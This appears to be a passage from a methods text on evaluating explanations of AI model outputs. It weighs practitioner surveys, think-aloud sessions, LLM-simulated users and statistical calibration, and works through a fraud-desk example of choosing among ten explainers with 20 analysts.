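Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about the problems that come up in their work, then planted six such problems in a census dataset, including the missing ages that Chen and colleagues later borrowed for the data-bugs task. Kaur's team watched 11 other data scientists examine a model with charts from either SHAP or a GAM. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the charts because the tools were popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

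Eleven people are too few to show how common such mistakes are, so the researchers put the same charts into a survey that 197 data scientists completed properly. About half of the respondents saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described what the scores explaining a single prediction meant, and 55% did not understand them at all. About two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not for deployment, and rearranging the names made no significant difference to that rating.

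This survey was informative because some of its questions had right answers, so respondents' opinions could be checked against their accuracy. Their confidence that they understood the charts correlated fairly well with their accuracy in reading them (r = 0.49). Their confidence that the explanations or the model were reasonable correlated with that accuracy much less closely.

Even practitioners' confidence in their own understanding may not reliably indicate how well they understand. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those given ready-made explanation charts spent a fifth as long on the task as those without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. In an exploratory analysis, lower confidence and lower usability ratings tended to go with more accurate answers, perhaps because people who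 found the work awkward looked harder at the data.

### Which qualities matter for which purpose

A developer can also use a survey to decide what to build. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people to rate how important 12 qualities of an explanation were for purposes such as decision support, improving a model and auditing it. They recruited 35 explanation researchers through a snowball sample that started with 25 contacts. They also recruited 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets, because the crowd workers' survey was about an AI system for personal investment. The workers first had to pass a short training task on what the 12 terms meant.

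For decision support, the two groups together gave the highest rating to showing how certain the AI is (4.31 out of 5), followed by openness about the explanation's own limits (4.24) and faithfulness to the model (4.22). Covering everything the model uses scored 3.34 for decision support and 4.28 for auditing. This difference makes sense because an auditor has to check the whole model, while an analyst has one payment to deal with. A list of feature scores doesn't show how certain the AI is or what the list's own limits are. The experiments comparing LIME and SHAP for the fraud desk could not have revealed that users might want something that neither provides.

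The researchers and the crowd workers did not always agree. For decision support, the researchers rated the ability to answer follow-up questions highest (4.29), while the workers ranked it seventh (3.81). Liao and colleagues suggest that researchers' growing interest in interactive explanations may have influenced their answers. Specialists in explanation may therefore be a poor guide to what users want.

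Nobody in either group had used the explanations they were imagining. Giving only the necessary information came last for decision support (3.09), which is surprising given how much SHAP slowed the fraud analysts down. Survey respondents may consider brevity less important than analysts do when they have a queue of payments to clear.

### Six engineers and a test-failure report

Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, combined a survey with a group discussion at Westermo, which tests its network devices every night. When a test fails, engineers search the logs of several devices for the cause. The researchers built a single-agent system and a multi-agent system on GPT-5.4 to search these logs and write a report. Six practitioners rated the reports on two real failures.

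The ratings did not settle which system was better. The single agent's report had the higher median on all six measures for one failure, while the other system's report had the higher median on all six for the second. The median usefulness ratings differed by 1.5 points for one failure and 2 points for the other. The practitioners saw one report from each system per failure, so their ratings probably reflected how convincing those four reports were. In the discussion, most said they could see no systematic difference between the systems.

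The discussion was more useful than the scores. Participants said the reports helped little with simple or familiar failures, but might be more helpful with unfamiliar ones or for less experienced colleagues. They valued the section of relevant log entries even when they rejected the proposed cause, because the entries gave them a place to start. They found the system's stated confidence hard to interpret and wanted direct links to the logs. They also worried that a plausible but wrong diagnosis would influence an investigation long after the engineer had put the report aside.

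These comments suggest a different product, one that finds evidence and leaves the diagnosis to the engineer. Comparing the two existing systems would not have suggested it. But these are the opinions of six experienced people, and nobody tested whether novices benefit more. Without an independently established cause for each failure, Jansson and colleagues also could not check whether the reports that people found convincing were correct. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), a senior nurse makes the same guess about clinical staff, saying that juniors need explanations more than senior people do. This is plausible, but the juniors' own decisions would be better evidence.

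### Questions to put to practitioners

Practitioners are the best judges of whether a study has tested the right part of their job. A researcher may spend months finding out which explanation helps analysts approve or reject a payment, when the analysts most want help deciding whether to escalate it. Practitioners are also the best source on what is missing from an explanation or doesn't belong in it. Several doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study remarked that the features in the explanations made little physiological sense, which is one possible reason the explanations had no effect.

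Practitioners partly control whether they use a system, so their answers about using it are more informative than their answers to most other questions. Among the same doctors, trainees rated their likelihood of using an AI system for sepsis prescriptions at 2.55 out of 5, and consultants rated theirs at 2.16. A hospital should take low scores like these seriously, since it can't easily make a consultant read advice. High scores would be less informative, because it is easy to say you would use a system without ever using it. A month's trial with usage logs would be a better test.

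A practitioner's reason for preferring an explanation can matter more than the preference itself. A neonatal doctor in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* favoured one method because "it fits with my ground truth". An explanation that matches a doctor's beliefs may be quick to read and easy to check, but if the doctor and the model share a mistake, it will make both seem more certain. Asking for the reason reveals this risk, but not how often it leads to a wrong decision.

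Practitioners' answers also cannot establish whether an explanation improves their decisions, reduces the merchant's losses or helps them catch the model's errors. To judge this, practitioners would need to know what they would have decided without the explanation and which of their decisions were wrong. Experience doesn't supply either piece of information, so the problem applies to veteran analysts as much as to new ones.

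The merchant can still learn more from a questionnaire by including a few questions with right answers, as Kaur and colleagues did. It could show every analyst the same payment and explanation, and ask what a red bar means. If one analyst in a think-aloud session had taken the bar as proof of fraud, the survey would show how many others made the same mistake.

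## Weighing and combining the two kinds of evidence

A merchant that has trained simulated users, surveyed its analysts and measured some of the analysts' decisions may find that the results disagree. Even if they agree, the merchant has to decide how much weight to give the results from simulated users. Researchers follow three main policies, which this section calls screening, substitution and statistical calibration.

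### Three policies

Screening is the most cautious way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Researchers simulate many designs and then test the promising ones on people. Chen and colleagues proposed SimEvals for this purpose, and Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley take the same view of language models in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, where they expect simulation to complement user testing, not replace it. The main argument for screening is that a misleading simulation wastes a place in the human study, but the people in that study still determine whether the explanation helps. Even if the simulated ranking were unrelated to the real one, researchers would do no worse than by choosing designs at random. Screening does harm only if the simulation tends to favour explanations that are worse for people, which could happen because a trained model can use long, detailed explanations that would overwhelm an analyst.

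Simulated participants can also reveal flaws in a study's design. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, had 50 simulated participants answer a draft questionnaire, then used a language model to search their written reasoning for signs that they had interpreted the same question in different ways. One survey asked how much people trusted scientists. A scientist would be rating their own profession, while someone who thinks science has become political would be answering a question about politics, and both might choose the same point on the scale. The simulated participants don't have to resemble real ones for this to work, because a question with several incompatible readings is a bad question regardless of who finds them. A check like this might have caught the instructions that misled many people in the SimEvals furniture pilots.

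In substitution, which goes much further, researchers show that simulated answers match human ones in some studies, then use simulated answers alone in related studies. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) collect the reasons supporters give for this in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Simulation can stand in for people who are hard to recruit, it allows very large samples, and simulated respondents don't tire of long questionnaires. The first reason applies strongly to professionals such as fraud analysts.

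Statistical calibration keeps some people in every study and uses their answers to correct the simulated ones. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human answers as the gold standard and a language model's predictions as observations that may or may not be informative, so that researchers can gain precision from the predictions without assuming they are accurate.

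### When simulated answers can replace human ones

Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, set out two conditions for using a language model in place of people. One is that the model's training data contained none of the scenarios the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise the model may match people on a published experiment because it memorised the results, and the match would be poor evidence about a new experiment. Of 53 comparisons between language models and people in a recent review, only one checked for this by testing the predictions on new scenarios.

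The published experiments that might persuade the merchant to trust an LLM user could well be in the LLM's training data, although the merchant's own screen is unlikely to be. The companies that make the largest models rarely disclose what they trained on, so researchers have to use models with open training data or test on material from after the training cut-off. A trained-model user largely avoids the problem because the researcher chooses its training cases.

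The other condition is that the simulation's errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares. Let Z be 1 when a payment comes with an explanation and 0 when it doesn't, and let ε be the simulated answer minus the human one. Then

simulated effect = human effect + (average ε when Z = 1) − (average ε when Z = 0).

Suppose analysts judge 68% of payments correctly without the explanation and 70% with it, while an LLM user scores 80% and 90%. The LLM overestimates the analysts' accuracy by 12 points without the explanation and by 20 points with it, so it shows a gain of 10 points where the analysts gained 2. An LLM that predicts individual answers well can still give a biased estimate of the gain. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which labels with 90% accuracy biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only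 about 40% of the time.

Studies of explanations are especially likely to break this condition. Analysts can skip an explanation, which an LLM user doesn't do, so the simulation's error will tend to change when an explanation is shown. The simulation can still rank the two conditions correctly if the difference between them is large enough in humans, but its estimate of the gain will be wrong. Checking whether the errors are equal also requires human answers both with and without the explanation, and a researcher with enough of those would hardly need the simulation. Substitution therefore seems a poor way to establish that an explanation helps people, even if the simulated answers have closely matched human ones elsewhere.

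### How far a simulated result should change a belief

For screening, the merchant needs to know how strongly to favour an explanation that did well in simulation. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the chance of a positive simulation if the explanation helps people, divided by the chance of a positive simulation if it doesn't:

LR = P(positive | helps) / P(positive | does not help).

Multiplying the odds before the simulation by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If the merchant initially thinks there is a one in four chance that an explanation helps, the odds are 1 to 3. A positive simulation result with a ratio of 3 makes the odds even, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

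The largest set of figures comes from social science. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 simulating the participants. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the main effects found in people replicated, but 68% to 83% of the effects that were not statistically significant in people were significant in the simulations. Using the highest figure for each, the ratio of the two rates is 0.81 / 0.83, or about 1, so a positive result is almost no evidence that people would show the effect. If one explainer in ten helped, a simulation with those rates would flag about eight of the ten, and each flagged explainer would still have about a one in ten chance of being the one that helped.

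The same calculation works for human studies, where power is the chance of detecting a real gain. The rows for human studies below assume a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false positive.

| Evidence | Positive if it helps | Positive if it doesn't | Ratio for a positive result | Ratio for a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, highest rates | 81% | 83% | 0.98 | 1.12 |
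| Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 | 75% | 72% | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| Human study with 30% power | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |
| Human study with 80% power | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.21 |

If a small human study finds a gain, that is much stronger evidence than a positive simulation with these error rates. Finding no gain is very weak evidence, because a small study would probably miss a gain even if it were real. Such a result would lower a one in four chance of a real gain only to about one in five.

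A ratio of 1 is probably too pessimistic for a well-run simulation today. The 81% and the 83% are both maxima and may come from different models, and all three models are well behind the current best. Some of the original null results may have been real effects that the human samples were too small to detect, which would make the models' false-positive rate look higher than it was. An effect counted as replicated only if it had the same sign as in people, but where people had shown no effect, a simulated effect in either direction counted as a false positive. If the false positives split evenly between the two directions, the ratio for a result in the predicted direction would be about 2. The true figure may be lower, since a language model can often guess which result the researcher expects.

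A significance test also discards information about the size of an effect. Simulated participants vary less than people do, and GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than the original ones for 97% of effects. Almost any difference can therefore become significant, especially when the researcher can add more runs for a few cents. The size of a simulated effect, compared with the other candidates, should be a better guide than its significance.

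The economist Steve Bickley describes a 2026 study in *Nature* that supports this. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 survey experiments on almost 120,000 Americans and had it answer as respondents with various backgrounds. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper from the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. However, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

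These results are compatible with those of Cui and colleagues. A model that doubled every effect but kept the order would correlate perfectly with people and still turn many negligible effects into significant ones. A correlation of 0.85 is too high to expect for ten explainers, because it comes from experiments on many topics, whose effects differ a lot, whereas the differences between LIME and SHAP on one screen are likely to be small. The *Nature* study found lower correlations in a second archive of 15 "megastudies", which each compare many interventions, though these were still about as good as those of pooled expert forecasts.

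The merchant can't simply halve a simulated gain, because simulations sometimes understate the real effect. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that GPT-4o-mini's predictions of how often people would click on alternative news headlines recovered only 39% of the real effect. The size and direction of the error seem to depend on the task and the model, so the merchant would need human results from its own task to know what to correct for.

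When several results agree, researchers can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the errors are independent. Simulations with five language models may share a bias, so if their results all favour the same explanation, they should count for much less than five separate studies. The errors in a simulated study and a human one are closer to independent, unless both have the same flaw, such as a control condition that leaves out the fraud score.

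### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

The best-known form of statistical calibration is prediction-powered inference. It estimates an average human answer, such as the share of payments analysts judge correctly with SHAP, as

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ − λ [ (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) ].

The ordinary estimate, (1/n) Σ Yᵢ, is the average of the n human answers. Inside the brackets, (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) is the average simulated answer on the n cases that people judged, and (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) is the average simulated answer on N cases that nobody judged. The difference between these two averages indicates whether people happened to get easier or harder cases than usual, and λ sets how much of that difference to subtract.

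Suppose analysts are right on 70% of their payments. An LLM user is right on 84% of the same payments and on 82% of 5,000 others. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 70 − 0.5 × (84 − 82) = 69%. The analysts' payments seem to have been slightly easier than the others, so the estimate is one point below their score. The LLM user's 14-point overestimate does not distort the estimate, because it affects both averages in the brackets and cancels. This works only if both sets of payments come from the same population and neither was used to train the language model.

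To measure the effect of an explanation, the researcher makes this estimate for each condition and subtracts one from the other. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) compare several ways to do this in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. One uses a separate λ for each condition, which helps when the simulated user predicts people's behavior better in one condition than in the other.

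If r is the correlation between human and simulated answers, the best λ is r times the standard deviation of the human answers divided by that of the simulated ones. If the simulation is useless, r is 0, so λ is 0 and only the human average remains. With the best λ and unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate falls from σ²/n to σ²(1 − r²)/n, where σ² is the variance of the human answers. So n experts are worth about

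n / (1 − r²)

experts without the simulation. At r = 0.5, 20 experts count as about 27. At r = 0.2 they count as 21, and at r = 0.7 as 39.

The r in the formula is the correlation between individual people's answers and the simulated answers to the same questions within one condition. It differs from the 0.85 in the working paper and the rank correlations that Kenny and colleagues report, which compare averages for whole interventions. Single answers are much harder to predict than averages.

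The gains in practice have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.35. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, applied the method to two large social surveys with 100 human responses and gained at most 14%. At those rates, 20 experts would count as about 23. Better models should help, but people often answer the same question differently on different days, and no model can predict that variation.

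A simulated user that is given only the payment may predict which payments are hard, but it can't predict which analysts are careless. The correction then reduces the uncertainty from the choice of payments but not from the choice of analysts, which is a further difficulty when the group of experts is small. Researchers have tried to predict individuals with "digital twins", language models prompted with a person's earlier answers or an interview. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, twins of 1,000 people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, though a twin can often be right by giving the most common answer. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they were modelled on.

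The merchant also cannot find out in advance how much the correction will improve precision. If 20 analysts' answers had a correlation of 0.5 with the simulated ones, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the corrected estimate could be as precise as one from anywhere between 20 and 49 analysts' answers alone. The estimate is also guaranteed to be unbiased only when samples are large. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the bias reliably would be just as happy using the human data alone. For a fraud desk, the answer may often be yes.

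Calibration doesn't save much on recruitment either. The manual for Van Loon and Kanopka's software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), works out how to spend $5,000 when a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The recommended plan spends 97% of the money on human answers, even though the example's invented data have correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, much higher than researchers have achieved in practice.

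### When the results conflict

A simulation and a human study sometimes appear to conflict because they used different screens, controls or measures of success, or because one result is too imprecise to contradict the other. Most of the remaining conflicts arise because the two studies support different claims, both of which can be true.

When a simulated user does better with an explanation but the experts' decisions don't change, the evidence still supports the claim that the explanation contains a predictive signal a learner can extract. It doesn't yet support the claim that the explanation helps these experts. If the confidence interval for the experts includes a worthwhile gain, as it did in the fraud study, the next step is a larger study of the same kind. If it doesn't, the merchant can check whether the analysts' unaided decisions already reflect the signal, in which case the explanation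 adds nothing. If they don't, a few think-aloud sessions may show whether analysts skip the explanation or misread it. The merchant might also get more from the trained model by using it as a second fraud detector, since the simulated users in the fraud study flagged some of the frauds that the analysts approved.

Experts may be enthusiastic about an explanation that made no difference in simulation. Their enthusiasm shows that they find it useful and might well use it, but leaves open whether it improves decisions. The simulated user may have failed to learn, or the experts may combine the explanation with knowledge that the data lacks. They may also value something that the simulation didn't measure, such as speed, or just like how the explanation looks. The cheapest next step is to ask them for cases in which the explanation changed their decision. If they mention outside knowledge, the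 merchant should measure decisions with the explanation, without it, and with a placebo. If they mention speed, the merchant should time them. If they can't name any cases, and training a second simulated user on more data also reveals no signal, an expensive experiment is hard to justify.

A think-aloud session may reveal a misuse that the simulation missed, such as an analyst who takes a red bar as proof of fraud. The simulated result still shows that the explanation contains useful information. But the simulated user learned from labelled cases how to read the bars, and the analyst didn't, so its gain is no longer a good guide to what analysts would achieve. If the explanation cuts regret by two points for analysts who read it correctly and raises it by six for those who don't, it does harm overall once more than a quarter misread it. One misreading among five analysts is compatible with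 a rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, so the next step is to ask the whole desk a comprehension question. If the misreading is common, the merchant can reword the label and compare decisions under the old and new wording. It can also program the misreading into a simulated user to estimate how much it raises regret.

When a survey and measured decisions disagree, the decisions show whether performance improved, and the survey is better evidence of whether people will want the screen. If analysts like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, the merchant should check whether they miss more of the model's mistakes with it, as people did with the more popular explanation in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. An explanation that only makes the work more pleasant may still be worth keeping, provided the interval rules out a serious loss. If analysts dislike an explanation that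 does improve their decisions, the gain may not last. Participants in an experiment tend to read what the researcher shows them but may ignore it a month later, so the next study should be a live trial with usage logs.

### Choosing among ten explainers with 20 analysts

Suppose the merchant has ten candidate explainers and 20 analysts, who can each spare about four hours. At a minute per payment, each analyst can make about 240 decisions. The merchant could test everything at once, with ten explanation conditions and a control that shows only the payment and the fraud score. Alternatively, it could use simulation to cut the ten explainers to two, have five analysts think aloud with those two, and save the other 15 analysts for the experiment.

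The second fraud experiment gives a rough idea of the precision to expect. With 500 payments per condition, the 90% interval for the difference in regret between SHAP and the score alone extended about 2.9 points on either side of the estimate. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of decisions.

| | Ten explainers and a control | Two explainers and a control |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts in the experiment | 20 | 15 |
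| Decisions per condition | 436 | 1,200 |
| Frauds per condition, at a 15% rate | 65 | 180 |
| 90% interval for a difference in regret | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| Chance of detecting a real two-point gain | 28% | 55% |
| Chance that at least one useless explainer appears to help | up to 40% | up to 10% |

These figures assume that decisions are independent, so they are somewhat optimistic for both plans. The shorter list is still clearly better, provided the simulation doesn't remove the explainers that work.

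Before simulating anything, the merchant should agree with the desk's managers on the costs of each kind of error and on the smallest gain worth having, say a 1.5-point reduction in regret for no more than five extra seconds per payment. It should also use past decisions to estimate how much better analysts could do with the information already on their screens. If there is little room for improvement, the merchant can stop there.

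If there is room, the merchant trains a simulated user for each explainer and one for the control. All the simulated users see the fraud score and judge the same payments, and the merchant measures their regret. It repeats this with at least two kinds of learner and with both small and large training sets. It also tests each explainer with its explanations shuffled among payments. If an explainer never beats its shuffled version, the merchant does not advance it on the basis of the simulation.

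The explainer that does best across these runs takes one of the two places. This is worthwhile even if the simulation is mediocre. If simulated and real gains correlate at 0.5 across explainers, and both are roughly normally distributed, the explainer ranked first of ten in simulation will on average have a real gain 0.77 standard deviations higher than one picked at random. At a correlation of 0.2, the advantage is 0.31 standard deviations.

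The other place should go to an explainer whose value depends on what analysts know, such as one that retrieves similar past cases, because the simulation is most likely to underrate that kind. The five analysts who will do the think-aloud sessions can help choose it by looking at mock-ups and predicting which would change their decisions. In the *Nature* study, combining the language model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, though those forecasts were about other people's behaviour. An LLM-simulated user can meanwhile check the draft instructions for ambiguous wording. The merchant shouldn't use the simulated user to rank the explainers without human results to check its ranking against.

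Each of the five analysts then thinks aloud while reviewing about 20 payments with each explainer. Five people will probably reveal any misreading that affects at least a third of the desk. The merchant fixes the wording and, if the changes are large, asks a couple of the same analysts to try again.

The other 15 analysts do the experiment in silence. Each judges 80 payments in each of the three conditions. The merchant assigns each of 1,200 past payments to three different analysts, one per condition, so that the payments are equally hard in every condition, which may not have been true in the fraud study. A third of the analysts start with each condition, so practice doesn't favour any condition. The payments keep the real fraud rate, and analysts can escalate as they normally would. The sample should include some payments that the fraud model scored badly, which the merchant analyses separately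 to see whether an explanation makes analysts repeat the model's mistakes. Afterwards, and before anyone learns their results, the analysts answer a short questionnaire that tests their comprehension and asks whether they would keep the explanation switched on.

Simulated answers could also make the final estimate more precise, but a 13% gain would narrow the interval only from 1.9 points to about 1.8, so the merchant can reasonably leave them out.

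The merchant should write down in advance what it will do with each result. If the whole interval for an explainer's reduction in regret is above zero, and the extra time is acceptable, the explainer goes into a live trial. If the interval excludes a gain of 1.5 points or more, the merchant drops the explainer. Often the result will meet neither condition, because the experiment has a 45% chance of missing even a real two-point gain. The main question is then still open, so the merchant can reasonably use the analysts' opinions and the time per payment to decide whether to run a trial.

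The live trial shows the explanation on a random half of payments for a month or more and records whether analysts open it. It will produce many more decisions than the experiment did, but it won't show how often honest customers are rejected. The merchant eventually learns which approved payments were fraudulent, while a rejected payment leaves no record of whether the customer was honest. To measure wrongful rejections, the merchant would have to let a small random sample of rejected payments through and accept occasional fraud.
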